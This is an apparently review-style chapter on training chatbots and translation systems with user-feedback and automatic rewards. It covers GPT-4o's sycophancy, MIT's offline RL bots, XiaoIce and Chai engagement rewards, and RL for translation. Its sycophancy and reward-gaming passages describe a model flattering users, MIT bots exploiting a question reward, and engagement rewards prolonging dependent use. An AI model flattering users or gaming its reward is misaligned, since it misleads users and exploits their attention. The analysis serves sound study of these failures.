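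To see how this can happen, suppose the main reward gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs-based reward gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If the thumbs-based reward has a weight of 0.3, the frank reply scores higher, 0.95 to 0.84. If the weight is 1, the flattering reply scores higher, 1.4 to 1.3. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights or an experiment that removes only the thumbs-based reward, so how much it contributed is uncertain. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the update relied too much on short-term feedback. It also lists thumbs ratings among the signals the company ordinarily uses to shape its models, so the ratings themselves were not new.

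The checks before release didn't stop the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. That trial's measures included thumbs ratings and users' preferences between replies. Much the same kinds of judgments had been used as a reward in training, so the trial was unlikely to reveal the flaws in those judgments. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy and may block a release over it even if users' ratings are good.

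Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a similar bias in a reward model that predicts whether a user will give a reply a "Love" reaction. These reactions are sparse but correlate with whether users keep coming back. Across ten past updates of the assistant, the predicted rate of Love reactions correlated with the actual rate at 0.95. The paper nevertheless recommends combining the model's score with separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because the score alone would mainly reward a positive tone.

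Meta's figure of 0.95 and the Montreal team's 0.19 measure different things. The Montreal team predicted the rating of a single conversation, while Meta predicted an average over many replies, in which individual moods and accidents largely cancel out. Meta's figure also rests on only ten updates, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.80 to 0.99 if the updates count as independent. The result still suggests that, with enough users, a company can predict how people will react on average despite noise. But averaging doesn't remove a preference that many users share, such as one for praise.

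### Complaints in assistant logs

Most users never press a feedback button, but some object in their next message, as Hancock and colleagues' crowd workers did. Researchers have looked for such reactions in public logs of conversations with assistants. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes them in its title as a way to understand users "but noisy as a learning signal". The study draws on two collections, LMSYS-chat-1M and WildChat. People came to LMSYS-chat-1M to compare anonymous models, so the conversations are short and contain many odd or badly defined requests. A complaint there may come from someone deliberately testing a model's limits. WildChat users received free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations, which are longer and closer to everyday use.

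*WildReward* (2026), which trains a reward model on WildChat, reports that in a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, about 82 percent expressed no opinion of the previous reply and 17 percent were negative, leaving about 1 percent positive. Praise is probably rare because satisfied users move on to their next request. Hancock and colleagues had the same difficulty in 2019, when their classifier could recognize bad replies but not outstanding ones. eBay's star ratings were skewed the other way, with five stars for more than half of the titles.

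Some of the complaints are also unjustified. *WildReward* found users objecting when a model had correctly refused a sensitive request. A reward model trained on those objections would learn to score correct refusals as mistakes. Collecting more objections wouldn't help, because users usually complain when they are refused an answer they shouldn't get.

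## Live chat experiments: sentiment and engagement as rewards

*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) derived rewards from how people reacted to a chatbot, such as whether they laughed, complained, wrote long answers or stopped answering. Unlike the teams in Cambridge and Montreal, this Massachusetts Institute of Technology group trained the model that wrote the replies word by word. A penalty for diverging from the original model kept the bots' English readable, but crowd workers rated every trained bot below the model it had started from.

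### The conversations and the rewards

Over several months, the researchers put more than 40 chatbots on a public website. The bots had different designs and were trained on film dialogue or Reddit conversations. The log contained 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a bot's reply, about a tenth as many as eBay's star ratings.

The researchers then computed several rewards from the text of the conversations:

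- Sentiment: DeepMoji, a program trained on Twitter messages to predict which of 64 emojis fits a text, scored the user's answer. Happy emojis raised the score and unhappy ones lowered it. A related reward checked whether the user's happiest message came later than the unhappiest.
- Laughter: the number of times "ha" occurred in the user's answer.
- Words typed: the length of the user's answer.
- Conversation length: the number of turns before the user left.
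- Semantic similarity: how close the bot's reply was in meaning to the user's message, according to a network that turns sentences into vectors.
- Questions: half a point if the bot's reply contained a question word such as "how", and half a point for a question mark.

The total reward was a weighted sum, with each part contributing between 12 and 16 percent. A bot can earn the question reward whatever the user does. It can also raise the similarity reward by repeating the user's words, although Jaques and colleagues classify similarity as a human reaction.

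The researchers divided the length reward among the replies by giving reply n in a conversation of N turns a reward of 0.5^(N−n) × N. In a conversation of ten turns, the ninth reply earns 5 points, the eighth 2.5 and the first about 0.02. Most of the credit therefore goes to the replies just before the user left, even though one of them may have been the reason for leaving.

### Why untried replies look better than they are

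The training method was Q-learning, which the Montreal team had used to choose whole replies. Here it estimates how much reward will follow if the bot writes a particular word next, for each of the 20,000 words in its vocabulary. Each estimate depends on later ones through the rule

Q(s, a) = r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all next words a′).

In this formula, s is the conversation so far, a is the chosen word, r is the immediate reward, and s′ is the conversation with that word added. The discount γ, here 0.5, reduces the weight of later rewards. After the last word of a reply, s′ also includes the user's answer.

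Taking the highest estimate leads to overestimation. Suppose every next word is really worth 1, but the estimate for each word that never occurs at this point in the log is equally likely to be 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low. A single estimate is right on average, but the higher of two such estimates is 1.25 on average, and the highest of ten is almost certainly 1.5, because the rule favors words whose values are overestimated.

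A bot that learns online can correct its estimate of an overrated word, because it tries the word, gets a poor reaction and lowers the estimate. A bot that learns from a fixed log never gets that reaction, so the estimate stays inflated and also inflates the estimates for the words before it. The plain objective for translation logs had the opposite fault, because it taught the model to copy whatever was in the log.

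### A pessimistic estimate and a KL penalty

The first remedy used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. Jaques and colleagues computed each estimate of future reward five times, with different parts switched off, and kept the lowest result. If a word is common in the log, the five results might be 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and the lowest is close to the average. If the word is missing from the log, the results might be 0.2, 0.7, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.9, and the algorithm uses 0.2 even though the average is 1.1.

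The more important remedy was a KL penalty. The original model had learned from ordinary conversation, so it gives garbled sentences very low probabilities. The researchers trained the new policy π to maximize

(expected reward) / c − KL(π ‖ p),

where p is the original model and c sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log π − log p over the replies that the new policy writes. The objective therefore gives each word the adjusted reward

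r / c + log p(word) − log π(word).

Multiplying this by c gives the penalized reward that OpenAI later used for summarization, with c in place of β. The term log p favors words that are probable under the original model. The term −log π favors variety because it is largest for words that the new policy rarely uses.

The best policy under this objective has a simple form. Take a single choice among several replies, and write u for r/c + log p. The objective is then the sum of π × (u − log π) over the replies. At its maximum, moving a little probability from one reply to another brings no gain, so u − log π must be the same for every reply. Because the probabilities add up to one, that common value is log Z, where Z is the sum of exp(u) over all the replies. It follows that

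π(reply) = exp(u) / Z = p(reply) × exp(r/c) / Z.

The new policy therefore multiplies each original probability by exp(r/c) and rescales the results. The table shows an example with c = 2, the value used in the experiments. The log contains no garbled questions, and the reward estimate for them is far too high.

| Reply | Original probability | Estimated reward | Probability × exp(reward/2) | New probability |
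|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bland | 0.700 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.583 |
| Friendly | 0.299 | 1 | 0.493 | 0.411 |
| Garbled question | 0.001 | 4 | 0.007 | 0.006 |

Q-learning without a penalty would choose the garbled question every time. With the penalty, the bot chooses it 0.6 percent of the time and becomes noticeably friendlier.

For a sequence of words, the algorithm needs a value to pass back from each step to the one before. The highest value the objective can reach at a step is log Z, so this replaces the maximum in the Q-learning rule:

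Ψ(s, a) = r / c + log p(a | s) + γ × log(sum of exp Ψ(s′, a′) over all next words a′).

In the example, log Z is 0.18. The ordinary rule would have passed back 2, the garbled question's reward divided by c. The researchers also tested the penalty with the ordinary maximum, and with an average of several original models instead of one.

The method depends on the original model giving bad replies a low probability, so it does little to prevent replies that are fluent and probable but tiresome.

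### What the crowd workers thought

The researchers put the trained bots back on the website and recruited 90 workers from Mechanical Turk, who gave 718 ratings. A worker talked to each bot for at least three turns, then scored its quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy from 1 to 7, for a total between 5 and 35. Workers could also upvote or downvote individual replies. The votes in the table are standardized, so a negative number means fewer favorable votes than average.

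| Bot | Quality | Total | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no reinforcement learning | 3.11 | 18.59 | 0.19 |
| KL penalty, log-sum rule | 2.33 | 14.67 | 0.13 |
| KL penalty, several original models averaged | 2.60 | 14.44 | 0.13 |
| KL penalty, ordinary maximum | 2.38 | 13.98 | 0.02 |
| No penalty | 1.87 | 11.91 | −0.16 |
| No penalty, dropout estimates | 1.85 | 11.07 | −0.07 |
| Best of several words sampled from the original model | 1.64 | 10.58 | −0.23 |

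The penalty clearly helped. Its advantage was probably larger than the published totals show, because the five scores of the bot without a penalty add up to 10.92, not 11.91. Dropout alone made little difference. Jaques and colleagues adapted the method in the last row from earlier work on robot control and similar tasks. It uses the original model only to propose words. Its reward estimates can still drift, and it then picks the wrong word from reasonable options.

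The bot without a penalty asked a question at every turn and always wrote the maximum of 30 words or word pieces. One of its questions was "where did you say to me?" Jaques and colleagues regard both habits as ways of exploiting the reward. This explains the questions, which earned points directly, but no reward depended on the length of the bot's own replies. The long replies may instead have resulted from overestimation, with the bot always assigning a higher value to adding another word than to stopping.

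The bots with a penalty wrote recognizable English and became more polite, supportive and cheerful. The researchers measured the change by counting phrases such as "you're not alone" and "have a great day". Presumably users in the log had reacted well to such phrases.

The 2019 paper omits the first row of the table, but notes in a footnote that the trained bots drew more favorable reactions than the original model without getting better quality ratings. In the figures the group published a year later, the original model was about four points ahead of the best bot in the table. No trained bot scored above 2.6 out of 7 for quality. The experiment therefore shows that a KL penalty limits the damage from learning on a small log, but it doesn't show that learning from users' reactions improved the chatbot.

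### A larger log and a second test

The follow-up, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), used the 45,179 exchanges that remained after the researchers removed profanities and invalid messages. To choose rewards more carefully this time, they computed 30 candidates for the logged replies and checked which were higher for replies that users had voted up than for those voted down. Eight passed, including the user's sentiment and laughter. The researchers dropped conversation length because it failed this test.

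In the new test, 80 workers talked to each bot for at least six turns. Both studies included bots trained with the KL penalty on a single reward. The table compares these bots' total ratings, although the two studies started from different models.

| Reward | 2019 total | 2020 total |
|---|---|---|
| User's sentiment | 15.40 | 14.40 |
| Questions asked | 14.71 | 14.05 |
| Words typed by the user | 13.70 | – |
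| Improving sentiment | 13.60 | – |
| Conversation length | 13.57 | – |
| Manual votes | 13.00 | 14.53 |
| User's laughter | 12.98 | 14.28 |
| Semantic similarity | 12.43 | 12.85 |
| Words shared with the user's message | – | 14.60 |
| Sentiment of the bot's own reply | – | 12.05 |
| Avoiding repetition | – | 15.48 |
| None (original model) | 18.59 | 16.03 |

In 2019, sentiment was the best reward, 2.4 points ahead of manual votes. Jaques and colleagues concluded that implicit signals are a more scalable way to learn what people like, because users voted too rarely to provide a good training signal. The difference is barely significant on its own, and it is less convincing because sentiment was the best result out of eight. In 2020 the difference disappeared, with votes scoring 14.53 and sentiment 14.40, yet the 2020 paper repeats that implicit signals outperform votes. The sentiment bot's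 slightly higher quality score (2.60 against 2.53) and slightly more favorable votes are well within the margin of error.

The bot with the highest total score in 2020 was trained with a reward for not repeating itself, which requires no human feedback. Repetition was also the trained bots' main weakness. On diversity, the original model scored 4.05, while the two bots trained on all eight rewards with a KL penalty scored 2.65 and 2.30. The researchers suspect that the bots learned a narrow range of replies that had been well received in a small chat log. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because each repeated reply is probable on its own.

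On the total rating, the bots trained on all eight rewards scored 12.18 and 11.30, far below the original model's 16.03. The bot that avoided repetition came within 0.55 points of the original, a gap too small to show which was better. The number of ratings suggests that different workers rated the bots with single rewards, so comparisons between those bots and the others are rough. The paper acknowledges that its rewards did not raise quality ratings and leaves open what a chatbot should optimize.

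The researchers also chatted with the bots themselves to decide when to stop training and how to weight the combined rewards, so human judgment influenced the training in a way that the comparison of rewards does not show. A company that followed this method would still need people to check that the automatic rewards had done no harm.

### Rewarding a predicted mood

Shin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *HappyBot*, had the same idea but no users. Their reward was the sentiment that a second network expected in the user's next message. They built it in two steps:

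1. They trained a classifier to recognize whether a text was positive or negative, which it did with about 91 percent accuracy, and used it to label messages in recorded conversations.
2. They trained a predictor to guess the label of the next message from the conversation up to that point. It was right about 71 percent of the time.

The model learned from its own samples through REINFORCE with a learned baseline, combined with maximum-likelihood training on human replies to keep the language readable.

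For comparison, Shin and colleagues trained another model to make its own replies more positive. The difference matters when a user has bad news. In one example, a speaker had frozen with fear when about to board a roller coaster. The model trained to sound positive replied that it sounded like a lot of fun, while the one trained on the user's predicted mood guessed that the speaker had been scared.

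Crowd workers rated replies to 50 recorded conversations, with three workers per reply, on scales from 1 to 5:

| Source of the reply | Empathy | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 3.01 | 3.17 | 2.97 |
| Rewarded for its own sentiment | 3.18 | 3.19 | 3.14 |
| Rewarded for the user's predicted sentiment | 3.33 | 3.59 | 3.33 |
| Human | 3.65 | 3.75 | 3.72 |

The order agrees with the 2020 results, in which rewarding the user's sentiment led to a higher total than rewarding the bot's own. But unlike the MIT bots, this model beat its supervised starting point. One likely reason is that it kept training on human replies. Another is that workers judged single replies to fixed conversations, so a model that gave every user the same warm answer would not have annoyed anyone. The experiment also can't show whether users would have felt better, because it used only predicted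 moods.

*WildReward* found that this signal is scarce in logs from current assistants. People who want a document corrected have less reason to show their feelings than people chatting for company.

### XiaoIce and the length of a conversation

Long before these experiments, Microsoft had designed a chatbot to increase the time people spent with it. XiaoIce, launched in China in 2014, is a companion with the persona of an 18-year-old girl. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports 660 million users in five countries. Microsoft measured success by the number of conversation turns per session, averaged over one to six months. This rose from 5 for the first version to 23 for the fourth, and stayed there. In Microsoft's user study, conversations between people averaged 9 turns.

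Zhou and colleagues describe conversation as a reinforcement learning problem with turns per session as the reward, but they didn't use a policy-gradient algorithm to train XiaoIce on that reward. Rules and classifiers decided which of about 230 skills should respond, and engineers wrote many of the skills' policies by hand. The engineers tested changes on groups of live users and compared the groups' conversation lengths and numbers of active users. One change, a component that switched topics when the user's messages became bland, such as "OK" or "I see", lengthened the average session by half a turn.

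Zhou and colleagues recognized that a chatbot can inflate this measure with replies such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?", which prolong the current conversation, but few people return to a bot that talks like that. They argue that averaging over months removes most of the incentive to give such replies. Useful skills have the reverse effect, because a bot that dims the lights at the first request shortens the session but may keep the user coming back.

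Their own data shows that conversation length can also fail to reflect improvements. In a three-month test on the social network Weibo, a component that detected users' emotions and adapted the replies made no significant difference to turns per session, but the number of active users there grew from 0.5 million to 5.1 million. Some of that growth may have had other causes, but a team that looked only at conversation length would have discarded the component.

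### Engagement rewards at Chai

By 2023 Chai Research, which runs an app where millions of people talk to artificial friends and fictional characters, had trained a reward model on such signals and tested it on a large scale. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with a six-billion-parameter language model, fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made it dull. They trained a much smaller model to predict whether a reply would keep the user talking. For every message, the chatbot wrote four replies and the app displayed the one with the highest predicted score.

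This procedure, called best-of-N sampling, leaves the chatbot's parameters unchanged. It also limits how much the chatbot's output can change, because the selected reply is always one of four ordinary samples. No reply can become more than four times as probable as before, so a garbled sentence with a probability of 0.001 can rise to 0.004 at most, however high its reward score.

The labels cost nothing to collect. In one version, a reply counted as bad if it was the last one or two before the user stopped writing. That is the reverse of the length reward in the 2019 experiment, which gave those replies the most credit. In another version, a reply was bad if the user pressed a button to get a different one. The researchers tested reward models for 30 days on separate groups of new users and compared each group with users who had no reward model:

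| The reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| keep writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model that lengthened conversations most increased user retention the least. The margins of error for the last column are about 4.5 points, so the gap between the first two rows is unlikely to be pure chance. In this test, the model with the 30 percent rise in retention lengthened conversations by only 16.8 percent, whereas according to the paper's abstract, a 70 percent increase in conversation length "translates to" a rise of over 30 percent in retention.

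Star ratings were less useful as labels. Of the replies users rated, 84 percent got the maximum of four stars, a skew also seen in eBay ratings. The rare low ratings contained most of the useful information. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get four stars had no clear effect on conversation length, while one that predicted whether it would get at least three increased length by about 10 percent.

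Scale probably explains much of the contrast with the earlier experiments. Chai's largest training set had 24 million replies, and gains grew steadily with the amount of data. Multiplying the data by ten added 11.4 percentage points to the increase in conversation length, and multiplying the reward model's size by ten added 5. The goals also differed, since Chai tested whether rewards based on engagement increased engagement, which they did, while the MIT researchers tested whether people would rate the chatbot more highly.

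### Is engagement a benefit?

People may talk to a chatbot for a long time because they enjoy it, because it keeps misunderstanding them, or because they are lonely and find it hard to stop. A reward for long conversations counts all three cases as successes and penalizes quick, correct answers.

Zhou and colleagues offer a partial defense of engagement rewards, arguing that over months frustrated users leave and well-served users come back. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) similarly treats turns per session as a short-term signal for information systems and repeated sessions as a long-term one. In the Chai experiments, avoiding unwanted replies brought back more users than prolonging conversations did, which supports this distinction. Irvine and colleagues add that a chatbot for casual conversation exists to entertain, and that captivated users will stay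 longer and return. On this view, users' choices to stay and return are better evidence of enjoyment than a rating scale.

This deals with frustration but not with dependence. A person who returns every night against their better judgment counts towards retention as much as one who is glad to return. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), an earlier account of Microsoft's system, presents the chatbot's longest sessions as proof of its value in people's daily lives. The longest lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and had 7,151 turns. Zhou and colleagues list the same session as a record, but also mention that XiaoIce now interrupts conversations after 30 minutes to protect users' health. Microsoft can't consistently treat every additional turn as a gain if it needs such a limit.

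The conversations Zhou and colleagues chose to publish are just as ambiguous. In one, a woman waiting for a late train writes that she is exhausted and says good night. XiaoIce replies that it isn't sleepy yet, and the conversation continues at length. They say the chatbot comforted her after a breakup and helped her regain her confidence. That may be right, but turns per session would have been just as high if she had lost a night's sleep and gained nothing from the conversation.

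Sentiment is a better measure than conversation time in one respect, because a frustrated user lowers it. But it favors replies that are pleasant to hear, as OpenAI found when it used thumbs-up ratings to train GPT-4o. In 2019, rewards based on users' reactions had already made MIT's bots more cheerful and supportive. Users responded more warmly to these bots than to the original model but then rated them lower.

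## Diagnostic experiments: what reinforcement learning changed in translation models

Human feedback may produce weak results because it contains too little information or because the training method cannot use it. Researchers can test the method separately by rewarding a translation system for its BLEU score, which avoids rater error and is available for every output. Several groups did this from 2015 onwards and reported gains of zero to three BLEU points. However, Google's human raters saw no improvement, and a 2019 study obtained the same gain from a reward that contained no information.

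### Training on the test score

The first of these attempts was *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues at Facebook (2015). They could not get REINFORCE to work from a random start, so their method, MIXER, begins with a model trained on references. It applies the policy gradient only to the last two or three words of each sentence and continues ordinary training on the rest. It then extends reinforcement learning backwards in stages until it covers the whole sentence.

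MIXER raised BLEU on German-English TED talks from 17.74 to 20.73. A rival method reached 20.12 without a reward, by feeding the model some of its own words during training while still teaching it to predict the reference words. Most of MIXER's gain in translation could therefore have come from reducing exposure bias rather than from the reward.

In a second task, writing headlines for news articles, the reward clearly mattered, but the improvement was narrow. Training on ROUGE-2 raised that score from 13.01 to 16.22 but lowered BLEU from 8.16 to 5.80, even though both measure overlap with the same reference headlines.

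*Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method that eBay's researchers later used to copy logged translations. The original version samples up to 100 translations of a sentence, compared with eBay's five, and adds the reference translation. *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction* (Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues, 2016) used the critic that Nguyen and colleagues later failed to adapt to ratings. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a much larger model. Google trained it with GLEU, the sentence score that Kreutzer and colleagues later adopted for their simulated ratings, as the reward and the average of 15 samples as the baseline.

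The table shows BLEU before and after these methods. The starting systems differ, so only the gain within each row is meaningful.

| Method | Languages | Decoding | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIXER | German-English | greedy | 17.74 | 20.73 |
| Actor-critic | German-English | greedy | 19.33 | 21.66 |
| Actor-critic | German-English | beam search | 21.46 | 22.45 |
| Actor-critic | English-French | greedy | 29.33 | 30.85 |
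| Actor-critic | English-French | beam search | 30.71 | 31.13 |
| Minimum risk training | English-French | beam search | 29.88 | 31.30 |
| Google | English-French | beam search | 38.95 | 39.92 |
| Google | English-German | beam search | 24.67 | 24.60 |

Greedy decoding picks the most probable word at each step. Beam search keeps several partial translations, extends each and drops the least probable, which takes longer but usually gives better results. The actor-critic gains shrink from 2.3 to 1.0 points and from 1.5 to 0.4 points when beam search replaces greedy decoding. So part of what the system learned was to produce, with greedy decoding, translations it could already find with beam search.

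Google's gains from reinforcement learning also overlapped with improvements to the decoder. Its engineers had added two corrections to beam search, one for its preference for short translations and one for source words it left untranslated. Reinforcement learning raised English-French BLEU on the development set by 1.7 points without these corrections but by only 0.8 with them, because the corrections had already fixed some of the same faults.

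### Google's human evaluation

Shen and colleagues had two people compare translations of 100 Chinese sentences by a model trained the ordinary way and a model trained with minimum risk training. They mostly preferred the second model's translations. Google ran a larger test and got a different result. It combined eight English-French models from before reinforcement learning into one system and eight from after it into another. People fluent in both languages then rated the systems' translations of 500 sentences from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

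| Source of the translation | BLEU | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Older statistical system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

BLEU rose by 0.81 points, but the human score fell by 0.02. Google offered three possible explanations: the sample of 500 sentences may have been too small, the BLEU gain may have been too small for people to notice, or BLEU may not match what people value in a translation.

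Between the older system and the first neural system, BLEU rose by 3.35 points and the human score by 0.59. At that rate, one might have expected another 0.81 BLEU points to raise the human score by roughly 0.14. Google published no margins of error, so the test can't rule out a gain of that size. It also can't distinguish the third explanation from the other two.

The result nevertheless led Google to leave reinforcement learning out of the experiments on its own production data. The method had added about three days of computing to six days of ordinary training, and according to the paper, the company doubted whether it improved translations or only the BLEU score. In those experiments, a better model and far more data still brought the system's scores close to those of human translations for several language pairs.

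### Larger models and untranslated text

By 2018 translation researchers had moved to the Transformer, the network design that large language models also use. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Wu, Tian and colleagues from Sun Yat-sen University and Microsoft tested whether reinforcement learning still helped Transformers trained on millions of sentences. They compared several versions of the method, using sentence-level BLEU as the reward.

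On Chinese-English news, the policy gradient alone raised BLEU from 24.29 to 24.72. Combining it with ordinary training on reference translations, weighted at 0.3, raised BLEU to 25.04. Combined training also raised BLEU by about 0.5 points each on English-German and English-Chinese. Wu and colleagues tried many weights but report no run that continued ordinary training for the same time without a reward, so some of the gain may have come from the extra training.

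The researchers also compared reinforcement learning with training on untranslated text, which takes fewer resources. In back-translation, a second system translates English sentences into Chinese, and the main system learns to translate that Chinese back into the original English. The references are genuine English sentences, so the model learns from well-written text. For untranslated Chinese sentences, the researchers used the main system's own best translations as references.

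| Training data for Chinese-English | Ordinary training | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Translated sentence pairs only | 24.29 | 25.04 |
| Plus English text (back-translation) | 25.24 | 25.58 |
| Plus Chinese text | 25.31 | 25.60 |
| Plus both | 26.13 | 26.73 |

The untranslated text alone added 1.84 BLEU points, and reinforcement learning added another 0.60. The two methods are therefore compatible, and their combined score was the best reported for this test set at the time. But a team with time for only one of them would have gained more from the extra text. The study used only BLEU, so it doesn't answer Google's question about human readers.

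In a result that became important later, the study found that a learned baseline made practically no difference (24.73 with it, 24.72 without), although baselines had been essential in earlier work. Wu and colleagues suggest that a well-trained model concentrates its probability on so few translations that a single sample already represents them well. The samples are then less noisy, but few are translations that the model would not have produced anyway.

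### Why sampling rarely finds a better word

This lack of variety is the starting point of Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. The researchers, at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argued as follows:

1. After ordinary training, the model gives most of the probability at each position to a handful of words.
2. REINFORCE learns only from words it samples, and it samples them from this same model. Researchers typically draw between 1 and 20 samples at a time and make at most 100 passes through the data.
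3. A better word further down the list is therefore unlikely to come up at all.
4. If all rewards are positive, every sampled word becomes more probable. The words the model already favored come up most often, so they gain first, even when a better one exists.

If the right word has a probability of 0.001 and the system draws one sample per pass, the chance of drawing that word at least once in 30 passes is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3 percent. Even this estimate assumes that the system writes the same preceding words each time, since different ones would change the word's probability.

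To see how long learning would take in good conditions, Choshen and colleagues simulated a single choice among 30,715 words and word pieces, with starting probabilities from a real Transformer. The right word earned a reward of 2, the ten words most probable at the start earned 1, and all others earned nothing. REINFORCE made the right word the most probable one within 100,000 updates only if it had started in second place. It failed from third or fourth place. From lower ranks, the word's probability hardly rose even after a million updates, roughly the number the researchers estimate for real training.

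In the real translation system, the model's first choice differed from the reference word about a third of the time. In around half of those cases, the reference word was not among its top three choices. If the simulation is a fair guide, reinforcement learning had little chance of correcting these words.

The simulation may be too pessimistic, because it treats each choice separately. A real network uses the same parameters for all sentences, so rewarding a word in one sentence can make that word more probable in similar sentences. Lawrence and colleagues had relied on this sharing to argue that translation systems could learn from deterministic logs. Choshen and colleagues acknowledge the difference, which is one reason they also experimented with a complete translation system.

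### A constant reward

"On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation" (Choshen et al., 2020) reports two experiments in which a German-English Transformer was trained with REINFORCE. In the first, the reward was an estimate of the final BLEU score, and BLEU on the test set rose from 30.31 to 30.73. In the second, every translation received a reward of 1, good or bad, and BLEU rose from 30.31 to 30.72.

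This control is similar to the shuffled star ratings at eBay, but the result is more surprising here because the real reward was known to be informative, since it was computed from the same kind of score as the test result. If training does equally well without that information, the reward can't have produced the gain.

Choshen and colleagues suspected a "peakiness effect", in which probability concentrates further on words that were already probable. A constant reward can cause this even though it favors no word on average. If a word has probability 0.9 and the learning rate is 1, the update rule from the opening section raises the word's logit by 0.1 when it is drawn and lowers it by 0.9 when any other word is drawn. The increase is nine times as common, so the changes cancel out over many draws. But with only one draw for each choice, the word becomes more probable in nine cases out of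 ten.

The researchers measured this concentration by entropy, which is high when many words have a realistic chance and zero when one word is certain. The translation system's average entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82 during training with the BLEU reward. The reference words that changed rank mostly moved from second place to first, as the simulation had predicted.

Two other results fitted their suspicion. Systems trained with different reward functions all scored between 30.73 and 30.84 BLEU. Subtracting a constant to bring the average reward to zero normally helps REINFORCE, but when they did this, the system stopped learning.

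The experiment shows that the 0.4-point gain didn't require an informative reward, but not that sharper probabilities caused it. If a decoder always takes the most probable word, making that word more probable changes nothing. Sharpening can affect beam search, which compares whole translations, but the researchers did not sharpen the original model directly and measure the result. Another possible cause is self-training. Giving every sample a reward of 1 amounts to training on the system's own translations as if they were references. In Petrushkov and colleagues' simulation, such training had raised German-English BLEU by 0.8 points without any feedback.

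Their paper also contains a proof about minimum risk training. Because the method compares translations only within each sample, it doesn't maximize the expected reward. In their counterexample, three outputs a, b and c have rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5, and a single parameter θ determines their probabilities:

p(a) = θ, p(b) = 2θ², p(c) = 1 − θ − 2θ².

The expected reward is θ + 0.5 × (1 − θ − 2θ²), which is highest at θ = 0.25, where it equals 0.5625. Minimum risk training with two samples settles at about θ = 0.295, where the expected reward is 0.5605, so very little reward is lost in this example. Choshen and colleagues note that the two points could be much further apart in other examples, but the proof alone doesn't show that the method does badly on real translations.

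### Repeating the tests on an unfamiliar subject

If a constant reward really worked as well as an informative one, collecting human ratings for this kind of training would be pointless. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, therefore tested the claims under more conditions. They changed three things:

- Exploration: they varied the temperature of the softmax. Above 1 it makes unlikely words more likely to be sampled, and below 1 less likely.
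- Reward scaling: they subtracted a running average, or rescaled the rewards in each batch to between −0.5 and 0.5. Both let the system learn to avoid poor translations, which is impossible when every reward is positive.
- Domain shift: they used two starting systems. One had already learned from references for the TED talks on which it then received rewards. The other had learned from general text and had never seen the talks.

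The rewards were BLEU scores for German-English translations of the talks. The table gives BLEU, averaged over three runs, on unseen talks translated with a beam of five. The last column shows how much the probability of the system's top word increased in the second setting.

| Training | TED system | General system | Rise in top word's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting system) | 34.12 | 20.35 | – |
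| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 | 115% |
| Policy gradient, raw rewards | 34.24 | 22.62 | 89% |
| Raw rewards, temperature 1.2 | 34.15 | 21.58 | 79% |
| Raw rewards, temperature 0.8 | 34.26 | 23.82 | 95% |
| Rescaled rewards | 34.30 | 23.50 | 88% |
| Running-average baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 | 95% |
| Baseline, temperature 0.95 | 34.51 | 24.86 | 95% |
| Minimum risk training, five samples | 34.68 | 27.08 | 104% |
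| References for the talks | – | 29.38 | 25% |

No method improved the system already trained on the talks by much more than half a point. Kiegeland and Kreutzer think this explains the earlier result, because a good reward and a useless one produce similar results when there is almost nothing left to learn. The reward made a large difference for the general system, where the best policy gradient method gained 4.5 points and minimum risk training gained 6.7, while a constant reward gained nothing. Training on reference translations of the talks gained 9.0 points, so learning from rewards alone achieved between half and three quarters of that gain.

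The reported constant-reward score for the general system equals the starting score exactly at every beam size, with no variation between runs. Kiegeland and Kreutzer mention that scores fell during this training, so they presumably kept the starting model. A smaller learning rate prevented the decline, but the average gain was only 0.09 points.

Their evidence against the peakiness effect is good but not uniform. Rescaling the rewards added almost a point of BLEU to the raw policy gradient without making the probabilities any sharper. References improved the system most and sharpened it least. But in the three runs that differed only in temperature, the sharpest system also had the highest BLEU, at 23.82, compared with 22.62 and 21.58 for the other two.

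These runs also complicate the case for exploration. If the main problem were that sampling never reaches better words, a higher temperature should have helped the general system. Instead, its score fell by a point at a higher temperature and rose by a point at a lower one. Kiegeland and Kreutzer explain that the talks differed from the model's training data, so samples drawn at a higher temperature were probably poor. Training on raw rewards reinforces even poor samples weakly. Temperature mattered less once a baseline was added, because training could then make those samples less likely.

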